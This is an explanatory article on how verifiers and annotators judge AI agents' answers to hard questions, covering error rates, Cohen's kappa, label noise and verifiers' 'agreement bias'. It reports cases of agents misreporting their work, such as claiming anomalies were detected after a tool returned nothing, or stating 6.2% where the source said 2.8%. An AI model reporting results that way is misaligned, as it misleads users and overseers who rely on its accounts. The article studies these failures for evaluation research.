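# Verifying answers to hard LLM-generated questions: difficulty, annotator disagreement and label noise

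## Questions, trajectories, verifiers and their errors

Answer verification is the step in building or testing an AI system where a person or a program decides whether the system's answer to a question is correct. Checking a sum takes a moment, but checking the answer to a question that needs dozens of web searches takes far longer, and the result is less certain when no person has worked through the question. Many of the questions now used to train and test AI agents (language models that can search the web, open files and run code) are of this kind because other language models write them.

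The model that writes a question also stores a *reference answer*, which graders treat as correct. A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's attempt, including its searches, tool calls, observations, reasoning and final answer. A *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether the trajectory or the answer is correct, and an *annotator* is a person who labels answers or trajectories. Trajectories can be very long. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected attempts at 90 research tasks. Each attempt took between 2 and 156 steps, with an average of 33.3. The average attempt contained 8.2 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), more than any model could read at once.

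### An invented example

This example and its names are invented. A language model writes the question "Which novelist was born in a port town, qualified as a pharmacist, published her first novel before she turned thirty, won a national literary prize in the 1970s, and died in the country of her birth?" It stores "Edda Marholm" as the reference answer.

An agent takes twenty steps to answer the question. It starts from lists of prize winners, drops several names, and by step eleven has settled on Tove Lindqvar. A biography confirms the port town and the pharmacy diploma. Her publisher's website says she published her first novel at 27, and the prize list shows that she won in 1974. At step eighteen the agent opens an obituary, which reports that Lindqvar died in a hospital abroad and that her family buried her in her home town. The agent mistakes the place of burial for the place of death.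 At step twenty it returns "Tove Lindqvar", with a paragraph claiming that she meets all five conditions.

Only four of the five conditions hold. The question asked for someone who meets all five, so the answer is wrong, and the verifier has to catch this. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar near miss by a real agent. The agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 within several constraints. It set the filters correctly and sorted by price, but then chose a car although a cheaper one was still visible in the filtered list.

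### Ways of judging the answer

A verifier that has the reference answer only needs to compare names. "Lindqvar" is not "Marholm", so it can reject the answer without having to check the twenty steps. This verdict is reliable only if Marholm is the only correct answer. If Marholm fails one of the conditions, or if a third novelist meets all five, the same comparison will reject correct answers, and models that generate questions make both mistakes.

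The comparison can be done by a short program or another model. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the data company Scale AI's account of its own practice, describes the trade-offs. A program is cheap and gives the same score every time, but it misses whatever its writer did not think to check and fails valid solutions that take an unexpected route. A model can handle varied wording and layout but is less consistent. The company's production judge gave three byte-identical copies of one piece of work scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

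Without a reference answer, the verifier has to work out whether Lindqvar fits. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case on problems with known answers. The verifier receives a problem $x$ and a response $r$ and returns $V(x,r) = 1$ to accept or $0$ to reject. The researchers withhold the known answer from the verifier and use it only to score its verdicts. This imitates ordinary use, where nobody has the answer yet.

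Judging an answer without a reference is feasible because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The agent had to search among all prize-winning novelists, while the verifier only needs five facts about one woman. Wan and colleagues use this asymmetry in their verifier, DeepVerifier. One module reads a summary of the trajectory, picks out the claims most likely to be wrong and turns each into a narrow question, such as whether a given source supports a given claim. A second module looks up the answers, and a third gives the verdict. In the invented trajectory, looking up the country where Lindqvar died would settle whether the answer is right. Asking only whether the answer seems right might well not, because the final paragraph is so tidy.

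The verifier can also judge different things. An *outcome* judgement is a yes or no on whether the agent achieved the goal; Rosset and colleagues put it as whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A *process* judgement is about how well the agent worked. They compute it from a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some points:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{points available on those criteria}}$$

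Process and outcome judgements differ most clearly when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. An agent that finds the right product, meets a login wall and reports it earns full process credit, even though the user still has no product. The judgements can also differ on near misses. If a rubric gives equal weight to each of the five conditions on the novelist, Lindqvar's trajectory scores 0.8, the threshold at which Rosset and colleagues count a process as successful when they need a yes or no. The outcome is still a failure. A "correct" label therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to the process or the outcome.

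Verifiers also differ in how they are built. A *prompted* verifier is a general-purpose model given instructions, which can be elaborate. The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues, for example, consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and it made 65 model calls to judge one typical trajectory. A *trained* verifier is a model whose parameters developers have adjusted using labelled examples. MiniCheck, for example, judges whether a document supports a statement. According to *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), MiniCheck's developers trained a model of 7 billion parameters on about 14,000 existing examples and 21,000 synthetic ones. The main argument for small trained verifiers is that running a very large model on every attempt in a training run is too expensive to be practical.

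Wrong labels mislead the people who measure a prompted verifier and revise its instructions. They also affect what a trained verifier learns. Wan and colleagues made training data for an 8-billion-parameter verifier by running DeepVerifier on 400 trajectories and keeping the verifications whose verdict matched the recorded truth. If the record had wrongly listed Lindqvar as correct, this filter would have kept a verification that approved her and discarded one that spotted the hospital abroad.

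### What the verdict is for

The most familiar use of a verifier is scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare agents. The choice of verifier can affect the score more than the choice of agent. Rosset and colleagues examined 594 trajectories that a small agent, Fara-7B, produced on the WebVoyager benchmark of web tasks. The agent's success rate was 74.6% under the benchmark's own verifier and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier's outcome judgement.

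Verdicts are also used to select among answers. Zhou and colleagues sample 64 responses to each problem, discard those the verifier rejects and measure the share of the remainder that is correct. The verifier's contribution is the increase over the share correct among all 64. If the verifier accepts Lindqvar here, the user may receive her name as the answer.

Verdicts have the most far-reaching effects when they are used in training. A verdict can serve as a reward, which makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it, or as a label on a trajectory used to train the next verifier. Accepting Lindqvar would reward an agent for confusing a funeral with a death, and could then teach another model that such a trajectory is correct.

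### The two-by-two table

Any yes-or-no verdict on an answer that is in fact right or wrong falls into one of four cells.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Verifier rejects** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- True positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN): the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.
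- True negative rate, TNR = TN / (TN + FP): the share of incorrect answers that it rejects.
- False positive rate, FPR = FP / (TN + FP) = 1 − TNR: the share of incorrect answers that it accepts.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP): the share of accepted answers that really are correct.

Not all papers use these names for the same cells. Wan and colleagues count the rejection of a wrong answer as a "true positive", because the verifier has found an error, so their precision and recall describe rejections. Their published percentages for a set of web tasks fit a sample of 90 answers, 48 correct and 42 incorrect. With those counts, we can convert the results for the three verifiers they compare, as follows.

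| Verifier | Correct answers accepted (of 48) | Incorrect answers accepted (of 42) | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 38 | 12 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Agent that checks the whole answer at once | 45 | 22 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Judge model that looks nothing up | 48 | 36 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The judge model in the last row accepts nearly all answers, including every correct one. Its precision of 0.57 is barely better than the 0.53 that comes from accepting all 90 answers. DeepVerifier rejects ten correct answers but accepts only a third as many wrong ones as the judge model. The sample is small and comes from a single agent, so the second decimals deserve little weight.

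TPR and FPR each use only one column of the first table, whereas precision uses both columns. Precision therefore falls when the pass rate (the share of attempts that are correct) falls, even if the verifier has not changed.

### Agreement between annotators

Using the table requires knowing which answers are correct. For hard questions, that knowledge often comes from annotators, and the usual check on them is to give two of them the same items and compare their answers. This measures agreement, which statisticians distinguish from accuracy. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement between raters "reliability". For example, two annotators who both skim the obituary will give the same wrong answer about Lindqvar.

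Raw percentage agreement flatters annotators, since two people who label at random still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance agreement is the agreement two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportion of successes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

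If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 answers and each labels half the answers successes, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each labels only a fifth of the answers successes, chance agreement rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, because two annotators who mostly choose "failure" will agree on most answers by chance. Kappa then falls to (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, even though the annotators still agree on 80 answers.

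The statistics notes *Measurement in Health and Disease* work through this second case and add a related one, in which an observer who answers "no" to every item also agrees 80% of the time with a colleague who answers "yes" to a fifth of them. Kappa for that pair is zero. An annotator who fails every trajectory without opening it would look as reliable on raw agreement as one who reads them all.

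Kappa's correction for chance makes it depend on the mix of items as well as on the care of the annotators. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding and agreed on 53, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes were fit. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They recommend reporting agreement for each category separately alongside kappa. In the 80% example with few successes, the annotators agree on 10 successes and 70 failures and split on 20. By the measure that Kowalska and colleagues use (twice the shared labels, divided by twice the shared labels plus the splits), agreement is 0.88 on failures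 and only 0.50 on successes.

The same effect appears in agent data. Rosset and colleagues had two annotators judge the outcome of 103 web tasks, then showed them the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and let them reconsider. Agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure. Failures became more common, and chance agreement rose from about 0.53 to about 0.63, as calculated from the published figures. Kappa on a set of hard questions, where few attempts succeed, is therefore not directly comparable with kappa on a balanced set.

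### Mislabelled and ambiguous items

When annotators disagree on an item, one of them may have made a mistake, or the item may have no single right label. A *mislabelled item* has one right label but was given a different one. For example, if an annotator marks Lindqvar correct, anyone who rereads the obituary will change that label.

An *ambiguous item* is one on which careful, informed annotators can defend different labels. Rosset and colleagues mention an agent that has to say where NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, is taking place. Whether it can leave out the secondary venue in Mexico City depends on what the user wanted, and more information about the conference won't settle that. Their convention for such cases is to judge by the user's primary intent and forgive small differences, such as rounding $5.95 to $6. This makes the labels more consistent, but an annotator with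 a stricter reading can still defend a different label.

Seo and colleagues turned the distinction into a rule for fact-checking data. They gathered items on which at least one model's verdict contradicted the recorded label and three other models, used as judges, rated its reasoning as sound. Two annotators then answered two questions about each item: is the model's reasoning correct, and is anything in the item debatable? An item counted as mislabelled if both annotators found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, as a model error if both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, and as ambiguous otherwise. Of 1,749 items, 117 were mislabelled and 159 were ambiguous.

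The two annotators applying the rule agreed on only 52.4% of the items on the first pass. The team then reviewed 171 of the disagreements to identify which were annotator mistakes.

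## How question difficulty changes what a verifier gets wrong

### Hard to solve, hard to check, long to read

A question is hard to solve if few attempts at it succeed. It is hard to check when someone who already has a proposed answer still needs a lot of work or expertise to tell whether it is right. A low pass rate shows only that a question is hard to solve. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is very difficult, but anyone can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they give the number. The novelist question is also hard to solve but easy to check.

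Proofs in advanced mathematics are hard in both ways. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians with access to the official solutions marked each step of solutions that language models wrote to olympiad problems. Marking one solution took 90 minutes on average, reviewing the marks took another 63, and the longest solution took up to four hours.

Length also slows verification, independently of difficulty. An agent's trajectory of several million tokens would be slow to judge even if every step were trivial, because the verifier first has to find the few steps that matter.

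### Harder questions, more rejected correct answers

The experiments of Zhou and colleagues vary how hard a question is to solve. Fifteen models took part: 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each one served both as a generator (the model that answers) and as a verifier. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks, eight in mathematics, one of college-level knowledge and three of reasoning in ordinary language. The difficulty score of a problem $x$ is its average pass rate over the set $\mathcal{G}$ of generators:

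$$d(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \hat{p}_G(x)$$

Here $\hat{p}_G(x)$ is the share of generator $G$'s 64 responses to the problem that are correct, so a higher score means an easier problem. The verifiers then judged eight responses from each generator to each problem, four correct and four incorrect wherever the 64 responses contained enough of both. This balance helps separate the verifier's behaviour from the effect of how many correct answers it receives.

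The researchers sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The share of correct answers that verifiers accepted (the true positive rate, or TPR) fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, in all three subject areas and for every family of models. The share of incorrect answers they rejected (the true negative rate, or TNR) showed no clear trend. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, quotes figures from that analysis, in which GPT-4o was the verifier and wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

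The main explanation is that a verifier without a reference answer tends to solve the problem itself and compare results. In one of the hardest problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back to hers. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour, and returning either of those two makes the bags match, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A model with 3 billion parameters answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as verifier, rejected the response. It agreed that two of the six balls would work, then gave the probability as 1/5.

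To see how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations alongside the correct answers. The verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, so this explanation doesn't cover most of them.

The same trends appeared with a larger open model, Qwen3-235B, and with two other sets of instructions for the verifier. The effect of difficulty also held under a measure of difficulty that needs no answer key, which is useful for newly generated questions. For this measure, a small model answers each question eight times, and the score runs from 0 if all the answers agree to 1 if they all differ.

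The exceptions to the steady TNR are the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which write out long reasoning before the verdict. On harder problems, they caught fewer errors and rejected more correct answers. Long-reasoning verifiers are the newer design, so the finding that difficulty doesn't affect the TNR may describe an older kind of verifier.

### Stronger models, fewer obvious mistakes

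The strength of the model that wrote the answer has a clear effect on the TNR. On the mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, with the same number of answers from each, so the gap is not due to strong models failing on different questions. The TPR changed much less. It was above 0.7 for most pairs of models and approached 1 for the strongest generators.

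Weak models often make mistakes that a reader can spot without solving the problem. One problem was to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly worked out that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and answered 100%. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the incomplete list, which leaves no contradiction to find. Zhou and colleagues checked incorrect responses for contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers, and found fewer of these in responses from stronger generators.

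This affects how much a verifier helps when it filters answers. On a group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's pass rate was 10.3 percentage points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors.

It also limits what a developer can infer from the steady TNR. Developers write harder questions because their agents have become stronger, so the two changes usually happen together. The harder questions then lower the verifier's TPR, and the stronger agents raise its FPR.

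### Why most accepted answers to hard questions can be wrong

A verifier's precision falls as the pass rate falls, even if its TPR and FPR stay the same, and it falls steeply on hard questions. Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, roughly DeepVerifier's rates on the web tasks in the previous section. Out of 1,000 attempts at questions with a pass rate of 70%, it accepts 560 of the 700 correct answers and 90 of the 300 incorrect ones, so its precision is 560/650, or about 86%.

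If the pass rate is 5%, the same verifier accepts 40 of the 50 correct answers and 285 of the 950 incorrect ones. Precision is now 40/325, or about 12%, because there are far more wrong answers to let through. Bayes' rule gives the general form, with $\pi$ as the pass rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

If harder questions also lower the TPR to 0.6, the verifier accepts only 30 of the 50 correct answers and precision falls below 10%. Most of the drop from 86% therefore comes from the lower pass rate, with the verifier's decline adding only a little. The table compares these two settings with a much stricter verifier.

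| Pass rate | Precision with TPR 0.8, FPR 0.3 | Precision with TPR 0.6, FPR 0.3 | Precision with TPR 0.8, FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86% | 82% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 67% | 94% |
| 20% | 40% | 33% | 80% |
| 10% | 23% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 12% | 10% | 46% |

A verifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3 accepts more wrong answers than correct ones once the pass rate drops below about 27%. To reach 90% precision at a 5% pass rate, it could accept only about 4 of the 950 incorrect answers in a set of 1,000, which means an FPR below 0.5%. Strong generators make precision worse. With the FPR of 0.83 that Qwen2.5-72B had on Qwen3-32B's mathematics, precision at a 5% pass rate would be about 6% even if the verifier accepted every correct answer.

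As questions get harder, a verifier's rejections become more reliable and its acceptances less reliable. At a pass rate of 5% and a TPR of 0.6, the verifier rejects 685 of 1,000 answers and is right about 665 of them, or 97%. The other 20 are correct answers, two fifths of the 50 in the set. A developer collecting correct trajectories for training would lose those 20 and get the remaining 30 mixed in with 285 wrong ones.

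The acceptance rate is also a poor estimate of the agent's success rate. In the example with a TPR of 0.8, the verifier accepts 32.5% of answers when only 5% are correct. If the developer knows the verifier's error rates, the true pass rate can be recovered from the acceptance rate $a$:

$$\pi = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.325 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05, as it should. On hard questions, however, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the measured rates. If the developer had measured the FPR as 0.28 instead of 0.30, the estimate would be 8.7% instead of 5%. Using error rates from easier questions can also distort the estimate, since the TPR depends on difficulty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that estimates accuracy using the TPR and FPR and can treat groups of items separately where the judge's performance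 is uneven. Grouping questions by difficulty would be a natural use of it.

### Can a model mark questions it cannot answer?

If a verifier works by solving the problem, better solvers should make better verifiers. Across all problems, Zhou and colleagues found a strong, nearly linear relationship between a verifier's pass rate when solving problems itself and its balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR, which is 0.5 for guessing). But the relationship varies with difficulty. It stays close to linear on problems of medium difficulty, which have an average pass rate of 40% to 50%. On hard mathematics problems, with a pass rate of 10% to 30%, balanced accuracy rises at first with solving ability, then levels off at around 0.65. On hard problems in the other two areas, balanced accuracy barely improves with solving ability.

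In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as verifiers. The researchers' explanation is that even the best solvers in the set were not good enough at these problems for their extra ability to improve verification. That fits the data, but it also means the plateau may be specific to these 15 models. A verifier that solved 95% of the same problems might well be more accurate.

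On hard reasoning problems with only a few answer options, some verifiers did worse than guessing. For example, if a verifier always chooses the same wrong option out of three, it rejects every correct answer and accepts only the wrong answers that match its own. If the wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the TPR is 0, the TNR is 0.5 and balanced accuracy is 0.25.

Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee that a model can verify answers to it. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their verification scores differed by about 0.1. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had earlier reported that a model judge misgraded basic mathematics problems it could solve. Telling the judge to solve the problem before grading did not fully help, because it often repeated the exact mistake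 in the answer it was grading. The proposed remedy was to have the judge write its own answer without seeing the other one, then add that answer to its instructions as a reference.

This stops the judge from copying a mistake, but the judge still depends on its own answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that answer is wrong. Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions whose reference answers they had corrected. Six models answered all 200 questions, and annotators judged each of the 1,200 responses three times. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure.

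Model judges then graded the same responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. In one version of the task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. With its own answers as references, GPT-4o's kappa with the annotators was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16, not far above chance, on questions it had answered incorrectly. Human-written references restored much of the agreement on the second group, so the lack of a correct answer explains a large part of the drop, though those questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

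A good reference helped even on questions that GPT-4o could answer. On those questions, kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, judged better with human-written references than GPT-4o did without them.

The measured benefit is probably somewhat inflated. The annotators saw the same human-written references as the judge, so the judge would tend to agree with the annotators even when a reference was wrong. The result also applies to LLM-generated questions only to the extent that their reference answers are correct, and wrong reference answers are common among hard questions.

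It is less clear how far these findings apply to agents. Every problem Zhou and colleagues used has a known answer that a program or model can compare with a response, and the verifiers used no tools. Checking an answer to such a problem often means solving the problem again, and a verifier that cannot solve it has few other ways to check the answer. On a search question, the verifier can instead look up whether the answer meets each condition, so the link between solving and verifying may be weaker there, provided the verifier does look up the conditions.

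### Checking frontier mathematics step by step

A verifier cannot compare final answers when the task is to prove something. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent olympiads, most published in 2024 or 2025, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of 2025, attempt them. They kept 200 solutions, of which 78.5% are open-ended, with no short answer to match. Fifty-two annotators marked the 1,860 steps in these solutions. A step counted as incorrect if it contained an error, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier incorrect step. Only 42 of the 200 solutions (21%) were correct throughout.

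The researchers tested 29 verifiers, none of which saw the official solutions. A verifier accepts a whole solution only if it accepts every step. The counts below follow from the published percentages for six of the general-purpose models.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Incorrect solutions accepted (of 158) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 15 | 0.69 |
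| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 32 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 | 132 | 0.24 |

GPT-4.1 accepts all but one of the correct solutions, but its precision is 0.25, barely above the 0.21 that accepting every solution would give. GPT-5 does far better, although OpenAI released both models in 2025. Precision figures for verifiers therefore become outdated quickly, and these are a poor guide to the best verifiers of 2026.

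When checking solutions step by step, the weaker verifiers accept almost every step, whereas on short-answer problems difficulty made verifiers reject correct answers. Llama-3.3-70B passed 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the incorrect ones. This is probably because a verifier with no answer of its own to compare has to find a specific fault, and accepts the step if it finds none. The solutions also come from strong models, whose mistakes are harder to catch. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human annotators caught the gap, but the verifier Seed-OSS-36B passed the step without mentioning it.

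Judges of agent trajectories also lean towards acceptance, but not every verifier does. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of short-answer mathematics problems, one model verifier accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of incorrect answers in a different test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Developers therefore have to measure both error rates for their own verifier and type of question.

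A verifier's results on easier material poorly predict its results on harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained verifier that scores individual steps, had led an older benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. Its score, which combines the true positive and true negative rates and is 100 for a perfect verifier, fell from 78.3 on that benchmark to 37.3 on the olympiad solutions. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

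A verifier can also reject a wrong solution for the wrong reason. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 incorrect solutions, but the published scores imply that it correctly identified the first error in only 107 of them. In the rest, it either marked a sound step as wrong or missed the first error and marked a later one. Someone who uses only the verdict wouldn't notice these mistakes, but they matter more if the verifier's explanation is given to the agent as feedback or used to train another verifier.

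Giving a verifier more time to reason improved its judgements of individual steps. The score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements was hardly better than a single one. Pandit and colleagues suggest that steps need careful checking in order, which hurried judgements cannot replace. The result also suggests that the quick judgements tend to make the same mistakes, since a vote only removes errors that differ from one judgement to the next.

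The researchers are more optimistic that verifying is easier than solving, and conclude that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. They had each of the three models that wrote the solutions mark its own steps, and on nearly all problems the share of steps it marked correctly was higher than the share it had got right when solving. This comparison favours the verifier too much, because a verifier that accepts every step without checking gets a score equal to the solving score, and catching a few obvious errors is enough to raise it. The TNR, which is the share of wrong steps a verifier catches, is a better test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in the other models' solutions, so Gemini was weakest as a verifier when marking its own work.

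## Why verifiers accept flawed agent trajectories

On hard short-answer problems, verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but when they judge agent trajectories, they more often err by accepting wrong ones. Accepting wrong trajectories is the more harmful error when pass rates are low, as they are on hard questions. Verifiers make this error partly because an agent usually ends by saying it has done the task, and the evidence that it hasn't may be one line in one of fifty screenshots.

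### How a wrong trajectory passes

Some verifiers treat the agent's closing claim as evidence. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving a team of agents that answers questions about industrial equipment. A user asked whether the water flow in a chiller had shown anomalies in a certain week. One agent downloaded the sensor data and confirmed that the file contained the right sensor. A second agent ran the anomaly-detection tool, which returned no output. The agent that writes the summary then reported that anomalies had been detected. A verifier would have no reason to reject this answer if it read only the question and the answer, and even with the whole record it would have to notice that the tool's output was empty.

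In the study by Wan and colleagues, the judge model that looked nothing up failed in a similar way. It caught obvious breakdowns but missed overconfident claims, invented facts and answers that relied on secondary sources. The other baseline could search the web, but it tended to check an answer by solving the whole task again, so it repeated the agent's mistakes.

A verifier may miss the decisive evidence in a long trajectory. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to report performance comparisons for an image-captioning model. The agent opened the abstract of the relevant paper, which gives an improvement of 2.8% on a standard captioning score, but reported 6.2%. Many verifiers would not compare the two numbers. Some read only the last few screenshots and miss earlier evidence. Others put all the screenshots into one prompt, so the model has to find one detail among dozens of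 images.

A verifier can also overlook a condition that the agent never met. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind with a certain attribute. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped. The verifier classified this as a success, although the agent had not filtered or sorted the results or checked out. Each step it took was a sensible part of shopping, so a verifier looking for strange behaviour would find none. These omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the screen contradicts the answer. For example, an agent that looks for the best ice hockey team in a conference but opens the table for only one of its two divisions leaves a record with no false statements.

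Finally, an agent can reach an acceptable answer through flawed reasoning. Suppose the agent in the invented example had found Edda Marholm, read that her family buried her in her home town, and concluded that she died in the country of her birth. If she did die there, the answer is right, but the reasoning is as bad as it was for Lindqvar.

### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues measured the tendency to approve flawed behaviour, which they call *agreement bias*, in models that read images as well as text. These verifiers judged about 1,300 trajectories from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on simulated websites, where an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 47% of the time. OSWorld has 369 tasks in desktop applications, where a specialist agent, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded 22% of the time. In a third environment, robomimic, a verifier supervised a simulated robot arm while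 it tried to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it.

The true labels for the web and desktop tasks came from the benchmarks' scripts, which can inspect the state of the website or computer directly. The researchers first repaired errors in the VisualWebArena scripts, which then agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a separate set of trajectories.

Andrade and colleagues tested 12 models, two of them both with and without long reasoning, for a total of 14 configurations. These configurations accepted between 80% and 96% of the successful trajectories but detected a much smaller share of the failures (the true negative rate, or TNR). Several TNRs were below the 50% that the team gives as the low end, including 34% for Gemini 2.5 Lite and 40% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Eight of the 14 configurations detected fewer than 60% of failures, and the best, GPT-5, detected 78%.

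GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 showed the bias on trajectories from the Gemini agent, so it is not a preference for a model's own work. It doesn't depend on a persuasive agent either, since the researchers left the agent's reasoning out of what the verifiers read. The verifiers wrote their own explanations of why a flawed trajectory was fine.

Most of the obvious remedies had little effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the web tasks, asking it to reason step by step raised failure detection from 44% to 47%. A rubric written for the benchmark raised it to 53%, but the share of successes accepted fell from about 90% to 83%. Long reasoning gave 55%. The rating scale also affected detection. The verifiers normally chose between success, partial success and failure, and the researchers counted partial success as failure. When the verifiers could choose only success or failure, detection fell from 47% to 36%,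 probably because "partial success" lets a model give a trajectory a lower rating without calling it a failure.

Andrade and colleagues report that agreement bias grows with the capability gap between agent and verifier. In the GPT and Gemini families, smaller verifiers detected fewer failures than larger ones (for example, 40% for GPT-4.1 Mini against 64% for GPT-4.1). But the smaller of the two Qwen3 models detected more than the larger one (57% against 51%), so size is not the only factor. The researchers also found the bias more severe on the trajectories of stronger agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 63% of the weaker desktop agent's failures and 47% of the stronger web agent's, though the tasks also differ, so the agent's strength may not explain the whole gap. This agrees with the earlier finding that strong generators make mistakes with fewer visible contradictions. A better verifier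 reduces the problem but does not remove it, since even GPT-5 missed 22% of failures, and improving the agent while keeping the same verifier makes it worse.

The cause is uncertain. Andrade and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to confuse what is true with what pleases the rater, and that models can't always retrieve information they have learned when a question comes in an unhelpful form. They tested neither explanation directly.

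### Why a majority vote does not help

One way to handle an unreliable verifier is to ask it several times and take the most common verdict, which works when the errors are random. If a verifier detects a certain failure with probability 0.7 each time, the majority of nine independent judgements detects it about 90% of the time. But if that probability is 0.3, the majority detects the failure only about 10% of the time, because the most common verdict is usually wrong. Voting makes the verifier's more likely verdict even more likely, whether or not it is correct. In a set with equal numbers of these two kinds of failure, a single judgement and the majority vote both detect 50% on average.

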